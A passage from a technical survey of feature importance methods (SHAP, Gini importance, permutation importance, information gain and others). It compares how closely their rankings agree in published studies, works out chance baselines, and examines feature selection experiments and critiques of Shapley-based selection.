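- Causally: setting it to a different value by intervention never changes the distribution of the label.

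Marginal and causal irrelevance are equivalent if the feature's values were assigned at random, as in a clinical trial. Conditional irrelevance is equivalent to irrelevance by risk if the chosen type of model can represent the true probabilities, both with and without the feature, and the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten mechanisms to see how importance scores behave when the definitions conflict. Each mechanism had 18 features, of which 12 were independent noise and six had a designed role. They generated seven datasets of 50, 500 and 5,000 rows for each mechanism. All ten mechanisms had numeric labels, and all but the last also had yes-or-no labels.

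| Mechanism | What determines the label | Features whose relevance depends on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sum of the six features | None |
| Quadratic | Sum of their squares | None |
| Pairwise products | Products of three pairs | None |
| Parity | Whether the signs match in each of three pairs | All six are marginally irrelevant but relevant otherwise |
| Dependent features | One feature from each pair | Its noisy copy is relevant only marginally |
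| Confounding | Hidden causes, with the features as noisy readings of them | All six are relevant except causally |
| Mediated chains | The last link in each of two three-step chains | Earlier links are relevant only marginally and causally |
| Redundant pairs | The average of two near-copies | The second copy is relevant only marginally and functionally |
| Quadratic proxy | The square of one feature from each pair | A noisy version of the square is relevant only marginally and by risk, for linear models |
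| Changing spread | One feature from each pair sets the mean and the other the spread | The spread features are irrelevant functionally and by risk |

The study measured the share of each method's total importance that went to irrelevant features under each definition. It applied most methods to the true function that generated the labels, which removed errors from model fitting, but computed impurity importance from a fitted CART tree. Methods based on prediction error also required an estimate of that error, which came from boosted trees for nine mechanisms and linear models for the quadratic proxy.

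On redundant pairs, impurity importance, integrated gradients and permutation importance all gave the second copies high scores, which was right by the functional definition but wrong by the conditional one. The classification of these copies is only approximate, because they are not exact copies and the function gives both members of a pair equal weight, so the second adds a little information. Because of that equal weight, changing the second copy would also change the label, although Raskutti and colleagues class it as causally irrelevant.

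SAGE did worse than every other method on the mediated chains because it gave credit to the earlier links. For example, suppose the first link has a variance of 1, each later link adds independent noise with a variance of 1, and the label equals the last link. On its own, the first link explains 1 unit of the label's variance, the middle link 2, and the last link all 3. Averaging over all orders in which the links can be added gives them 11%, 28% and 61% of the credit, so 39% goes to features that the function doesn't use. Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. A doctor who wants to intervene early in a chain of causes would want to see the first link in the ranking.

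When applied to the true function, integrated gradients and permutation importance give the earlier links exactly zero, because changing those inputs alone doesn't change the output. Impurity importance can also favour the last link because of masking.

The methods' relative performance was different under the parity mechanism, where integrated gradients and permutation importance identified the relevant features. LOCO, which measures how much prediction error rises when one feature is left out, failed to find the interaction, and impurity importance performed about as badly. Ideal SAGE would split each pair's contribution equally between its two features, but only if the models used to estimate the error had learned the interaction.

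In the parity result, integrated gradients and permutation importance explained a function that already contained the interaction, while impurity importance depended on a tree that had to learn it. The result therefore doesn't show that attribution finds interactions and impurity importance misses them. In the decoy benchmark, where TreeSHAP and Gini importance used the same forest, TreeSHAP found fewer of the parity features than Gini importance did.

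## Rank agreement measured on real datasets

The most direct test of whether SHAP and Gini importance agree would be to train a tree ensemble on each of many datasets and rank its features by both scores. Many studies of agreement instead compare two attribution methods, or compare SHAP with an importance score not based on impurity. A high correlation between two attribution methods is not evidence that either would match Gini importance.

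### SHAP and built-in importance scores

Software engineers train models to predict which files contain defects, then use importance rankings to learn what makes code fail. Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, found that only four of 29 earlier studies explained their choice of importance method. They also describe two research groups that reached opposite conclusions about whether the network of connections between files predicts defects. The groups had used different importance methods, so it was unclear whether the conflict came from the data or the methods.

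To see how much the choice of ranking method matters, Rajbahadur and colleagues used 18 datasets in which each row is a piece of code and the label records whether it had a defect. They first removed features that were highly correlated with others, which left 6 to 13 per dataset. They trained six kinds of model 100 times each on resampled rows, then dropped the rule-based kind because it predicted too poorly. For the other five, they ranked the features by SHAP, by permutation importance and by the model's built-in importance score. They gave the same rank to features whose scores did not differ meaningfully across the 100 runs.

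Rajbahadur and colleagues use a stricter top-k overlap than the one defined earlier, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. Two top-3 lists with two features in common score 2/4 = 0.5 instead of 2/3. The researchers class 0.5 as "small". For Kendall's τ, they call values of 0.3 or less "weak" and values above 0.6 "strong". The table shows each built-in score's median agreement with SHAP and permutation importance over the datasets.

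| Model | Built-in score, as they describe it | Top-1 overlap | Top-3 overlap | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Total fall in loss at the feature's splits | Low | Medium | Weak |
| Random forest | Permutation importance on held-out rows | High | Medium | Strong |
| Boosted trees | Number of splits on the feature | High | Medium | Strong |
| Logistic regression | Size of the coefficient relative to its error | High | Small | Weak |
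| Neural network | Combined absolute weights | Low | Small | Moderate |

Only the single tree's score resembles Gini importance, and it agreed poorly with SHAP. This fits the theory, since a single tree credits features in one order of splits and SHAP averages over all orders, but the study did not test this explanation. The random forest's built-in score agreed strongly with SHAP, but it was a form of permutation importance, so the result is not evidence about the forest's Gini importance.

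SHAP and permutation importance agreed closely. Their median top-1 overlap was high on every dataset, and Kendall's τ was strong for every model except the random forest on one dataset. Rajbahadur and colleagues still warn against treating the two as interchangeable, because a small change in a ranking can change which code a team tests first.

The five built-in scores agreed much less with each other. Rajbahadur and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which rates the agreement among several rankings from 0 to 1. W ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, with a median of 0.27, and no feature came first in all five rankings on any dataset. For five rankings without ties, W equals $(1+4r)/5$, where $r$ is the average Spearman correlation over all pairs, so even unrelated rankings average 0.2. The median W of 0.27 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.09.

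Each built-in score came from a different model, so some of this disagreement may come from differences between the models. The study does not compare the five models' SHAP rankings, which would have helped check this.

### Interactions and correlated features

Rajbahadur and colleagues suspected that interactions between features caused the disagreement. They tested this on a simulated dataset of 1,500 rows with six noise features and five relevant ones. The log-odds of a positive label were

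$$20x_1+10x_2+5x_3+2.5x_4+0.5x_5$$

where the relevant features were independent and normally distributed with variance 1. All the importance methods put $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the top three, in the right order. Rajbahadur and colleagues then added the products $x_1x_3$, $x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2$ to the formula. SHAP and permutation importance still had the same top three, but no feature was in the top three of all five built-in scores.

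The interactions seem too small to have caused this. Each product has a variance of 1, so together they contribute 3 of the total variance of 534.5, or about 0.6%. $x_1$ alone still contributes 75%, and any sensible importance score for an accurate model should rank it first. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The real datasets give little support to the explanation either. Rajbahadur and colleagues measured interactions with Friedman's H-statistic, which is near 0 when a model's output is the sum of one function of the feature and another function of all the rest. Every dataset had at least two features with an H of 0.3 or more, and 14 of the 18 had at least two with 0.5 or more. The built-in scores had an average W of 0.30 both on those 14 datasets and on the other four, where no feature reached 0.5. If interactions were the main cause of disagreement, the scores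 should have agreed better on those four. On the dataset with the highest W, 0.70, four of the six features had an H above 0.5.

Rajbahadur and colleagues also tried correlation-based feature selection, which keeps features strongly associated with the label and only weakly correlated with each other. After this selection, the single tree's median top-1 overlap with SHAP and permutation importance rose from low to high, and the top-3 overlap rose by one category for all five models. The neural network's top-1 overlap stayed low. The five built-in scores agreed on the top feature in four of the 18 datasets, up from none.

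The paper describes this step as removing interactions, but the method looks only at correlations, so it would discard features that matter only in combination. It also shortens the lists, which by itself raises the overlap. Two unrelated rankings share at least two of their top three features 18% of the time when there are ten features, and 70% of the time when there are five. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having fewer features to rank.

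### SHAP and information gain

In *Automated Data Engineering and Feature Selection* (July 2026), Valizadeh Sotubadi, Mahjourian and Nguyen recorded vibration, sound, strain and temperature during 217 3D prints and trained models to detect which parts had warped. For their best model, a random forest, they ranked the features by SHAP and by information gain, meaning each feature's mutual information with the label.

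The two rankings had no features in common in their top five. They shared about 30% of the top ten, and 80–100% once the lists reached 25 to 30 features. Valizadeh Sotubadi and colleagues conclude that the two methods select very different features when the list is short and more similar ones as it grows.

The increase is mostly arithmetic. The model had about 30 features, so a list of 25 must include most of them whatever the method. Two unrelated rankings of $n$ features share on average a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$:

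| Length of list | Observed overlap | Average overlap of unrelated rankings of 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | About 30% | 33% |
| 25 to 30 | 80–100% | 83–100% |

The observed overlaps are about what two random orderings would produce. Unrelated rankings of 30 features have no top-five feature in common 37% of the time, so even the empty overlap at five is unremarkable. The figures show little or no detectable relationship between SHAP and information gain on this dataset, but they don't show that the two tend to pick different features.

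Valizadeh Sotubadi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that SHAP accounts for the model and can capture interactions, while mutual information is calculated for each feature alone. There may be other reasons. Many of the features were summaries of the same signal, such as its mean, peak and amplitude. If these carry similar information about warping, their information gains are similar, but a forest may rely on some of them more than others. Estimating mutual information from 217 prints also adds error, which could reorder features whose true values are close.

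### How much agreement chance produces

Rank correlations need the same check. With five features, 5 of the 120 possible orderings have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.9 with any given ordering. These are the identical ordering and the four that differ from it by swapping two neighbours. Two unrelated rankings would therefore reach 0.9 about 4% of the time, and the threshold falls quickly as the number of features grows:

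| Number of features | Spearman correlation that unrelated rankings reach at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.6 between two rankings is weak evidence of a relationship with eight features but strong evidence with thirty. Exceeding the significance threshold only rules out unrelated rankings. If a dataset has a few strong features and many useless ones, almost any two reasonable scores will pass this test, and the analyst still won't know whether they agree about the features in between.

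The same problem affects cut-offs for disagreement. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), two explanations disagree to a "non-trivial" extent if they share less than 75% of their top features. One of the datasets had seven features, and the main comparison used the top five, so two unrelated rankings would share 71% of their top features on average, and any two rankings would share at least 60%.

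### Attribution methods compared with each other

Krishna and colleagues made disagreement between attribution methods a research topic. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought raw scores were not comparable across methods. The data scientists judged disagreement by comparing the top features, their order, the signs of their contributions and the relative order of features they cared about.

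Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the top-k overlap. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The other two are Spearman's correlation and pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order. Gini importance and information gain have no signs, so only four measures can compare them with SHAP.

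For the earlier lists V, W, X, Y, Z and V, X, Y, W, Z, feature agreement in the top three is 2/3, but rank agreement is only 1/3 because V is the only feature in the same position. Pairwise rank agreement is 0.8, and Kendall's τ is 0.6. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so reading 0.8 as a correlation would overestimate the match.

They then compared six attribution methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and four gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. One test used a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants. The methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on a logistic regression for the same data.

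Agreement also varied with what counted as a feature. For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were segments of the image. When the features were single pixels, two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. The two comparisons also used different methods, so they do not isolate the effect of feature size.

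In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the options, they chose it 67% of the time. Some participants gave reasons that had little to do with the explanations, such as how recent a method was or how often people used it for tabular data. Of the 14 who reported disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, and about a third had no clear way to do so.

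All these comparisons concern single predictions, and none of them involves Gini importance.

Two attribution methods designed for trees, SHAP and Saabas's path scores, agreed much better. Loecher and Wu (2021) compared them in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, using random forests and boosted trees on 164 classification datasets. For each feature, they correlated the SHAP values with the Saabas scores across the dataset's rows. The correlations were very strong for both kinds of model, and remained so after Loecher and Wu excluded roughly the less important half of the features, many of which had scores near zero that made the correlations unreliable.

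This does not directly test Gini importance. Saabas's scores are related to Gini importance, and Loecher and Wu suggest that this link could explain why SHAP shares some of Gini importance's biases. But Gini importance also uses the labels, which can change the ranking.

A correlation over rows also doesn't determine a feature's rank. If every Saabas score for one feature doubled, its correlation with SHAP would stay the same, but the feature could move up several places. Loecher and Wu therefore tested the global scores separately. For each dataset, they drew thousands of random subsets of features, retrained a model on each, and checked how closely the subset's total importance tracked the model's loss. SHAP and Saabas's scores did almost equally well. In a few datasets, subsets with more total importance under either method had a higher loss, which Loecher and Wu suspect was due to overfitting.

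For impurity itself, the closest comparison is still that of Sutera and colleagues, which covered single rows and mostly forests that split at random.

### A high correlation with one large disagreement

*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, May 2026) reports some of the highest correlations between global rankings. It splits a model's output into main effects, which each depend on one feature, and interactions. It then ranks features by the mean absolute size of their estimated main effects and compares the result with SHAP rankings of the same model. The table shows the Spearman correlations. DeepSHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks.

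| Dataset | Features | Boosted trees, TreeSHAP | Neural network, KernelSHAP | Neural network, DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 8 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| California Housing | 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Census Income | 14 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Electrical Grid | 12 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Pima Indian Diabetes | 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean | | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Ferrere and colleagues warn that these figures apply only to the global rankings. They don't show that the methods explain single predictions in the same way, or that either ranking is correct. The comparison also doesn't include Gini importance or information gain. Both rankings describe the output of the same model, so there was less reason to expect them to differ than there would be with SHAP and a score based on labels.

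The lowest correlation, 0.76 for Bike Sharing, comes from one feature. TreeSHAP ranks it third, with 9.9% of the total importance, while its main effect ranks seventh, with only 1.5%. Four other features each move by one place, and the remaining three don't move. The feature is probably the day of the week, going by the order in which the paper lists the inputs. Commuting would explain the gap, since the day may matter little on average but a lot at eight in the morning. SHAP gives each feature a share of this interaction between day and hour, whereas a main effect excludes it. KernelSHAP shows a similar gap for the neural network, with 10.2% against 2.1%.

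The mean of 0.91 does not show this disagreement about the third most important feature. Scores can also differ widely even when the rankings are highly correlated. For the neural network on California Housing, the correlation between the rankings is 0.98, but the third-ranked feature has 22% of the total importance by main effects and 11% by DeepSHAP.

### Features with little or no importance

In the Electrical Grid results, by contrast, much of the disagreement concerns features that hardly matter. Four of the twelve features have almost no effect on the neural network's output, together accounting for 0.9% of the total importance by main effects and 3.3% by KernelSHAP. Their order is close to arbitrary, but it affects Spearman's correlation as much as the order at the top. These four features contribute 18 of the 32 units of squared rank difference, or 56% of the gap between the observed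 correlation of 0.89 and 1.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from near-ties higher in the ranking. The four most important features each have between 13.1% and 13.6% of the total importance by main effects, so small changes in the scores can reorder them. Neither kind of disagreement would matter much to someone who wanted to know what the model depends on.

Unimportant features can also raise a correlation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained boosted trees on the Nomao dataset, and 31 of its 118 features had a SHAP importance of exactly zero. Gini importance and TreeSHAP both give zero to any feature that the trees never split on, so the two rankings would automatically agree about such features.

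Suppose two rankings of 118 features put the same 31 at the bottom, tied at zero, and order the other 87 at random. With average ranks for the ties, their Spearman correlation would be about 0.59. An analyst might report this as moderate agreement, although the rankings agree only about which features the model ignores. Dropping those 31 features before computing the correlation would reduce it to about zero.

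Reporting the correlation with and without the features that both methods score at or near zero would reveal both problems. Showing the scores next to the ranks would also let readers see which swaps are between features with nearly equal scores.

### Differences between samples

Even a single method can rank the same model's features differently when it explains different rows. Neuhof and Benjamini trained one model on bike-sharing data with seven features and computed TreeSHAP rankings from 1,000 separate samples of 50 rows. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples. Another, which swapped the positions of the month and working-day features, appeared in 29.1%.

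At these rates, two analysts who each drew 50 rows would get different rankings about 43% of the time. The difference would usually be small, since swapping two neighbouring features in a ranking of seven still gives a Spearman correlation of 0.96. But if the analysts compared SHAP with Gini importance, one might find a perfect match and the other might not, only because they drew different rows.

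Neuhof and Benjamini propose reporting a range of possible ranks for each feature. They compare every pair of features with a paired test on the absolute SHAP values and adjust for the number of comparisons. If a feature in a list of seven scores significantly higher than two others and significantly lower than three, it must rank third or fourth from the bottom. The ranges are narrower with 1,000 rows of the bike-sharing data than with 50. Every range for the 31 unused features in Nomao runs from 1 to 31, which correctly shows that their order is meaningless.

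These ranges tend to be too wide. In simulations, ranges designed to include all the true ranks at least 90% of the time almost always did. Goldwasser and Hooker object that adjusting for every pair makes the method miss many real differences, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Their alternative tests whether the top feature's score is significantly higher than all the lower ones, then does the same for the second, and stops at the first failure. If the first three features pass and the fourth fails, the analyst can trust the first three places, with a chosen error rate, but should not rely on the order below them.

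Resampling the explained rows captures only part of the uncertainty, because different training data would also have produced a different model. In another experiment, Neuhof and Benjamini repeatedly retrained a random forest on samples of 3,000 rows and ranked seven features by permutation importance, always on the same 600 rows. The models had similar accuracy, but the order of some features was still uncertain after ten models, and using forty narrowed the ranges.

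This variation matters especially for Gini importance, which depends on the training rows and the splits the algorithm chose for them. An analyst can check whether a mismatch with SHAP is larger than sampling error by retraining the forest on many resamples and computing both rankings each time. If SHAP rankings from different resamples typically correlate at 0.85, a correlation of 0.85 between SHAP and Gini importance is not evidence that the methods conflict.

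## Feature selection experiments

Feature selection means choosing some of the available features and training the final model on only those. A model with fewer features trains faster, is easier to explain and needs fewer measurements. Dropping noise features can also improve predictions, since the model has fewer chance patterns to fit. An experimenter can measure how much the difference between two rankings matters for prediction by training one model on each ranking's top features and comparing how well the two models predict.

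### Filters, embedded methods and wrappers

Trying every subset of features is rarely possible. There are about 20 million ways to choose 10 features out of 29, and each would need its own trained model. Researchers use shortcuts instead, which they classify by the role a model plays in them.

A filter scores the features before any training, for example by computing each feature's information gain and keeping the highest 50. Embedded selection uses scores from the training process. Gini importance works this way, since the algorithm already computes every impurity reduction while building the forest. A wrapper trains models on different sets of features and keeps the set that performs best. Forward selection is a wrapper that repeatedly adds whichever feature improves the model most.

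SHAP doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The usual procedure is to train one model on all the features, compute the attributions and keep the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Feature selection strategies*, call this an embedded method, while *Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* (2025) classifies it as a wrapper.

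A ranking also doesn't tell the analyst where to stop. Boruta, a wrapper that Kursa and Rudnicki published in 2010, gets its cut-off from the data:

1. Make a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow. Shuffling keeps the feature's values but breaks any link with the label.
2. Train a forest on the real features and the shadows together.
3. Give each real feature a hit if its importance exceeds that of the best shadow.
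4. Repeat with new shuffles, and keep the features that score more hits than luck would explain.

If a useless feature had a 50% chance of a hit in each round, it would score 15 or more hits in 20 rounds about 2% of the time. BorutaSHAP uses SHAP values as the importance score in step 3. The version in pyBIA, a Python package, can also use Gini or permutation importance.

Shadows offer some protection against the bias towards features with many values. A shuffled copy of the Titanic passenger ID has as many distinct values as the original and about the same Gini importance, so the ID would be unlikely to pass. But every feature has to beat the best shadow, and because the shuffled ID's importance is high, Boruta run on Gini importance might reject a useful feature that has only two values.

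### Why the top k may not be the best k

Ron Kohavi and George John proposed the standard definitions of relevance in 1997. A feature is strongly relevant if it adds information about the label even when all the other features are known, $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})>0$. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information when only some smaller set $S$ of the other features is known, $I(X_j;Y\mid S)>0$. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

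Suppose an alarm sounds only when its switch is on and its battery is charged. In a dataset about the alarm, the switch is on in half the rows, the battery is charged in 80% of all rows, and the two are independent. The dataset records the switch twice.

| Score | Switch | Switch, second column | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, bits | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.171 |
| Gini importance, random splits | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.133 |
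| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The three rankings agree perfectly, but the top two features in each are the wrong pair to select, because each score rates a feature without accounting for the others already selected. The two switch columns together predict the alarm correctly 90% of the time, the same as either one alone. One switch column and the battery predict it every time.

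Interventional SHAP might avoid the mistake, depending on the model. If the model uses only the first switch column, the values are 0.40, 0 and 0.16, which leads to the right pair. But if the model relies equally on both columns, the values are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.16, the same as in the conditional version.

Keeping only the strongly relevant features would be worse. The battery is strongly relevant, but each switch column is only weakly relevant because the other can replace it. A model given only the battery feature is right 60% of the time, no better than always predicting silence.

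mRMR, the filter that failed on parity in the decoy simulations, deals with duplicates by choosing features one at a time. Given the set $S$ of features already chosen, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$I(X_j;Y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}I(X_j;X_i)$$

mRMR scores each feature by its information gain minus its average overlap with the features already chosen. After mRMR has chosen one switch column, the other switch column scores 0.610 − 1 = −0.390 and the battery scores 0.171 − 0 = 0.171, so mRMR chooses the battery next.

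Another remedy is to remove some of the correlated features before ranking the rest. *ReSHAPe* (2026) does this before SHAP selection, in tests on medical images described by 285 features. Its F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was typically within 0.03 of the F-measure for SHAP selection alone, and it needed much less computation.

### Card fraud: SHAP against built-in importance

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of SHAP with tree models' built-in importance scores. Their dataset has 284,807 card transactions made in Europe over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They removed the time of each transaction because a model could memorise it, leaving 29 features. One is the transaction amount, and the other 28 are principal components, which are combinations of the original measurements that the data's publishers computed to keep it anonymous.

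They trained five kinds of tree-based model on the data: XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosting library), a single decision tree, a random forest, and extra trees (a forest with random split points). For each model they ranked the features by SHAP and by the built-in score, then retrained the same kind of model on the top 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 features from each list.

Wang and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy is useless here because a model that never reports fraud is right 99.8% of the time. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are frauds, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Random flagging would score about 0.002, and a perfect model would score 1. Wang and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation ten times, which gave 50 scores for each list of features, and tested the differences for significance at the 1% level.

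| Model | Built-in score | Built-in list better | SHAP list better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Gain | 3 features | 10 features | 5, 7, 15 |
| CatBoost | Its own default | 3, 5, 7, 10 | None | 15 |
| Decision tree | Gini importance | None | None | All five sizes |
| Extra trees | Gini importance | None | None | All five sizes |
| Random forest | Gini importance | None | None | All five sizes |

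When Wang and colleagues pooled the models and list sizes, built-in importance significantly outperformed SHAP. They recommend it over SHAP for large datasets, partly because it needs no extra computation. But 19 of the 25 separate comparisons were ties, and of the five wins for built-in importance, four came from CatBoost and none from Gini importance.

CatBoost's documentation defines its default importance as how much the prediction changes, on average, when the feature's value changes. So this score isn't an impurity measure either, and it is closer to an attribution than to Gini importance. The study doesn't explain why it did so well. Averaging SHAP values over 284,807 mostly legitimate transactions may have hidden features that matter only for frauds, like the rare condition in the earlier example. But that should have hurt SHAP with every model, and SHAP did consistently worse only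 with CatBoost.

The published rankings help to explain the ties. These are the overlaps for two of the models that use Gini importance:

| Length of list | Shared features, extra trees | Shared features, random forest | Average for unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) | 0.3 (10%) |
| 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) | 0.9 (17%) |
| 7 | 6 (86%) | 5 (71%) | 1.7 (24%) |
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) | 3.4 (34%) |
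| 15 | 13 (87%) | 11 (73%) | 7.8 (52%) |

This is far more agreement than chance would produce, since two unrelated rankings of 29 features would have the same top three once in 3,654 tries. Some of the comparisons could therefore hardly have had a winner. Both methods chose the same three features for the random forest, and the same three and the same ten for extra trees. Their five-feature lists for extra trees differ by one feature, with SHAP choosing component 4 and Gini importance choosing component 11.

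The ten features that extra trees chose with both methods are ranked in somewhat different orders, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. The order doesn't affect the retrained model, so a selection experiment detects a disagreement between rankings only if the disagreement moves a feature across the cut-off.

### Selecting before splitting

Wang and colleagues ranked the features on the whole dataset before cross-validating, so the labels of the test rows influenced which features the models received.

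Selecting features before cross-validation can make useless features look predictive. Suppose a dataset has 20 rows, and its labels and 10,000 features are all coin flips. About 13 of the features will match at least 17 of the 20 labels by luck. If an analyst picks one of these features and then cross-validates, it will predict the held-out rows with about 85% accuracy or better, because the analyst used those rows to choose it. Repeating the selection inside each training fold would give an accuracy of about 50%.

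The fraud study had 29 features and 284,807 rows, so the inflation is probably small. It also affected both methods, though not necessarily by the same amount. The significance tests have a more serious limit, because Wang and colleagues produced only one list per method and model. The 50 scores show how that fixed list performed on different splits of the same transactions, but not whether the method would produce a better list on another sample.

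There was also only one dataset, and it was unusual. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so the problem of duplicate features hardly arises. Frauds make up only 0.17% of the rows, and Glamocak (2024), in *Feature Importance in Imbalanced Binary Classification*, notes that researchers have paid too little attention to how such imbalance affects feature selection.

### SHAP against filters

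Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2020), in *From explanations to feature selection*, found that SHAP gave better results than three common selection methods. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, these were mutual information, an analysis-of-variance filter and recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly drops the least important feature and retrains. The experiments used XGBoost on eight small public datasets. SHAP took longer to compute than the other three methods.

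This doesn't contradict the fraud study, because the two studies compared SHAP with different methods. Mutual information and analysis of variance miss features that matter only in combination, but a ranking from XGBoost can include them, whether it uses SHAP or gain. SHAP's advantage over these filters may therefore come more from using a trained model than from SHAP itself. Marcílio-Jr and Eler did not include a built-in importance score, which would have separated these two explanations.

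*Comparative Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Feature Selection* tested a wider set of 14 methods, ten of them filters, on four datasets. The set did not include Gini importance.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Did SHAP come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or not, 33,716 emails | 137,481 words | Yes |
| Brown | Genre of 500 documents | 35,366 words | No, the chi-squared filter did |
| Arcene | Cancer or not, 900 samples | 10,000 protein measurements and decoys | Yes |
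| Ionosphere | Good or bad radar return, 351 signals | 34 | No, but it was close |

No method was best in every case. The chi-squared filter, which checks how unevenly a word is spread over the classes, did well throughout and was about 100 times faster than SHAP. Using every word worked best on the Brown documents, and feature selection improved results only slightly on the other three datasets.

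The study also measured the overlap between each pair of selected sets, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. On Arcene, the highest overlap was 9.9%, between two versions of Shapley selection. They shared about 18 features out of 100, compared with one expected by chance. Many of the methods predicted about equally well even though they selected mostly different features.

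On the Enron emails, the 3,000 words SHAP selected overlapped least with those selected by two filters. One filter's words predicted about as well as SHAP's and the other's did very badly, so low overlap with SHAP did not indicate how good a list was. Many words carry similar information about spam, so a model can do equally well with different ones, which explains much of this result. On the Brown documents, removing any method's top 200 words and selecting again barely changed performance. mRMR performed far worse after more than 1,000 words were removed, perhaps because it had already taken one word from each group of similar ones.

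SHAP and information gain can therefore select feature sets that overlap little, as in the 3D-printing data, yet give equal accuracy. Nearly identical sets can also differ in accuracy, as in the alarm example, where exchanging a single feature raises accuracy from 90% to 100%.

All these experiments measure the accuracy of a retrained model, not whether the attributions were faithful to the original one. As in the simulations, a faithful attribution scores worse if the original model relied on noise. When SHAP does worse in such a comparison, the cause may be a poor original model or redundant features, even if every attribution was exact.

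### Objections to selecting by Shapley value

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that the axioms that make the Shapley value attractive for attribution can work against selection. They support this with small counterexamples and then simulations.

The symmetry axiom is the clearest example. Giving two switch columns equal scores is fair when dividing credit, but someone choosing features wants to keep one and drop the other. Averaging over all subsets is also a problem, because the final model will use only one subset. A feature can get a high average from what it adds to subsets that nobody intends to use.

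Duplicates can also change the order of the other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes this objection too. With one switch column, the alarm model's mean absolute SHAP values are 0.40 for the switch and 0.16 for the battery. If the dataset recorded the switch three times and the model used all three columns equally, each switch column would get 0.13 and the battery would rank first.

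The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that carries all the available information about the label. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) gives the most damaging result, a proof that a feature outside this set can have a larger Shapley value than all the features in it combined.

An example with two coin flips reproduces this. The label is whether the coins match, and a third feature equals the label 99% of the time. The two coins determine the label, so the third feature is redundant. Dividing the label information among the features gives the redundant feature 0.61 bits and each coin 0.19 bits. The top two features are therefore the third feature and one coin, which predict the label 99% of the time, whereas the two coins together predict it every time. Dropping the lowest-ranked feature one at a time doesn't help, because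 the first feature dropped is a coin.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that giving importance to unneeded features undermines scientific discovery. If a redundant gene ranks near the top, a geneticist deciding which genes to study may waste months of laboratory work on it.

### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti (2026) accept the objection in *MinShap* and change how the contributions are combined. Their method takes the smallest amount a feature adds across all feature orderings and keeps the feature only if that minimum is above zero.

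In the three-step chain from the simulations, averaging gave the first two links 39% of the credit. Each adds nothing once the last link is known, so its minimum contribution is zero and MinShap drops it. MinShap keeps the last link because it adds something in every order.

Computing every order is impossible with many features, so MinShap samples them. If a redundant feature shares information with eight relevant ones, it adds nothing when it comes after all eight, which happens in one of every nine orders on average. Eight random orders include at least one such order 61% of the time, and 50 orders do so 99.7% of the time. But each contribution is estimated with some error, so every extra order is another chance for a relevant feature to get a low estimate by bad luck. In Zheng and Raskutti's simulations with 1,000 rows, MinShap missed more of the relevant features when it sampled more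 orders.

MinShap, run with 50 orders, was more accurate than three other selection methods on four simulated problems with 3,000 rows and 20 features. LOCO, the leave-one-out method from the simulations, kept too many features. A test based on the correlation between two sets of regression errors kept too few, and the lasso did well only when the problem was close to linear. Repeating LOCO on random halves of the data and keeping the features it chose at least 80% of the time was nearly as accurate as MinShap but took much longer. Zheng and Raskutti did not compare MinShap with a plain SHAP or Gini ranking in these tests.

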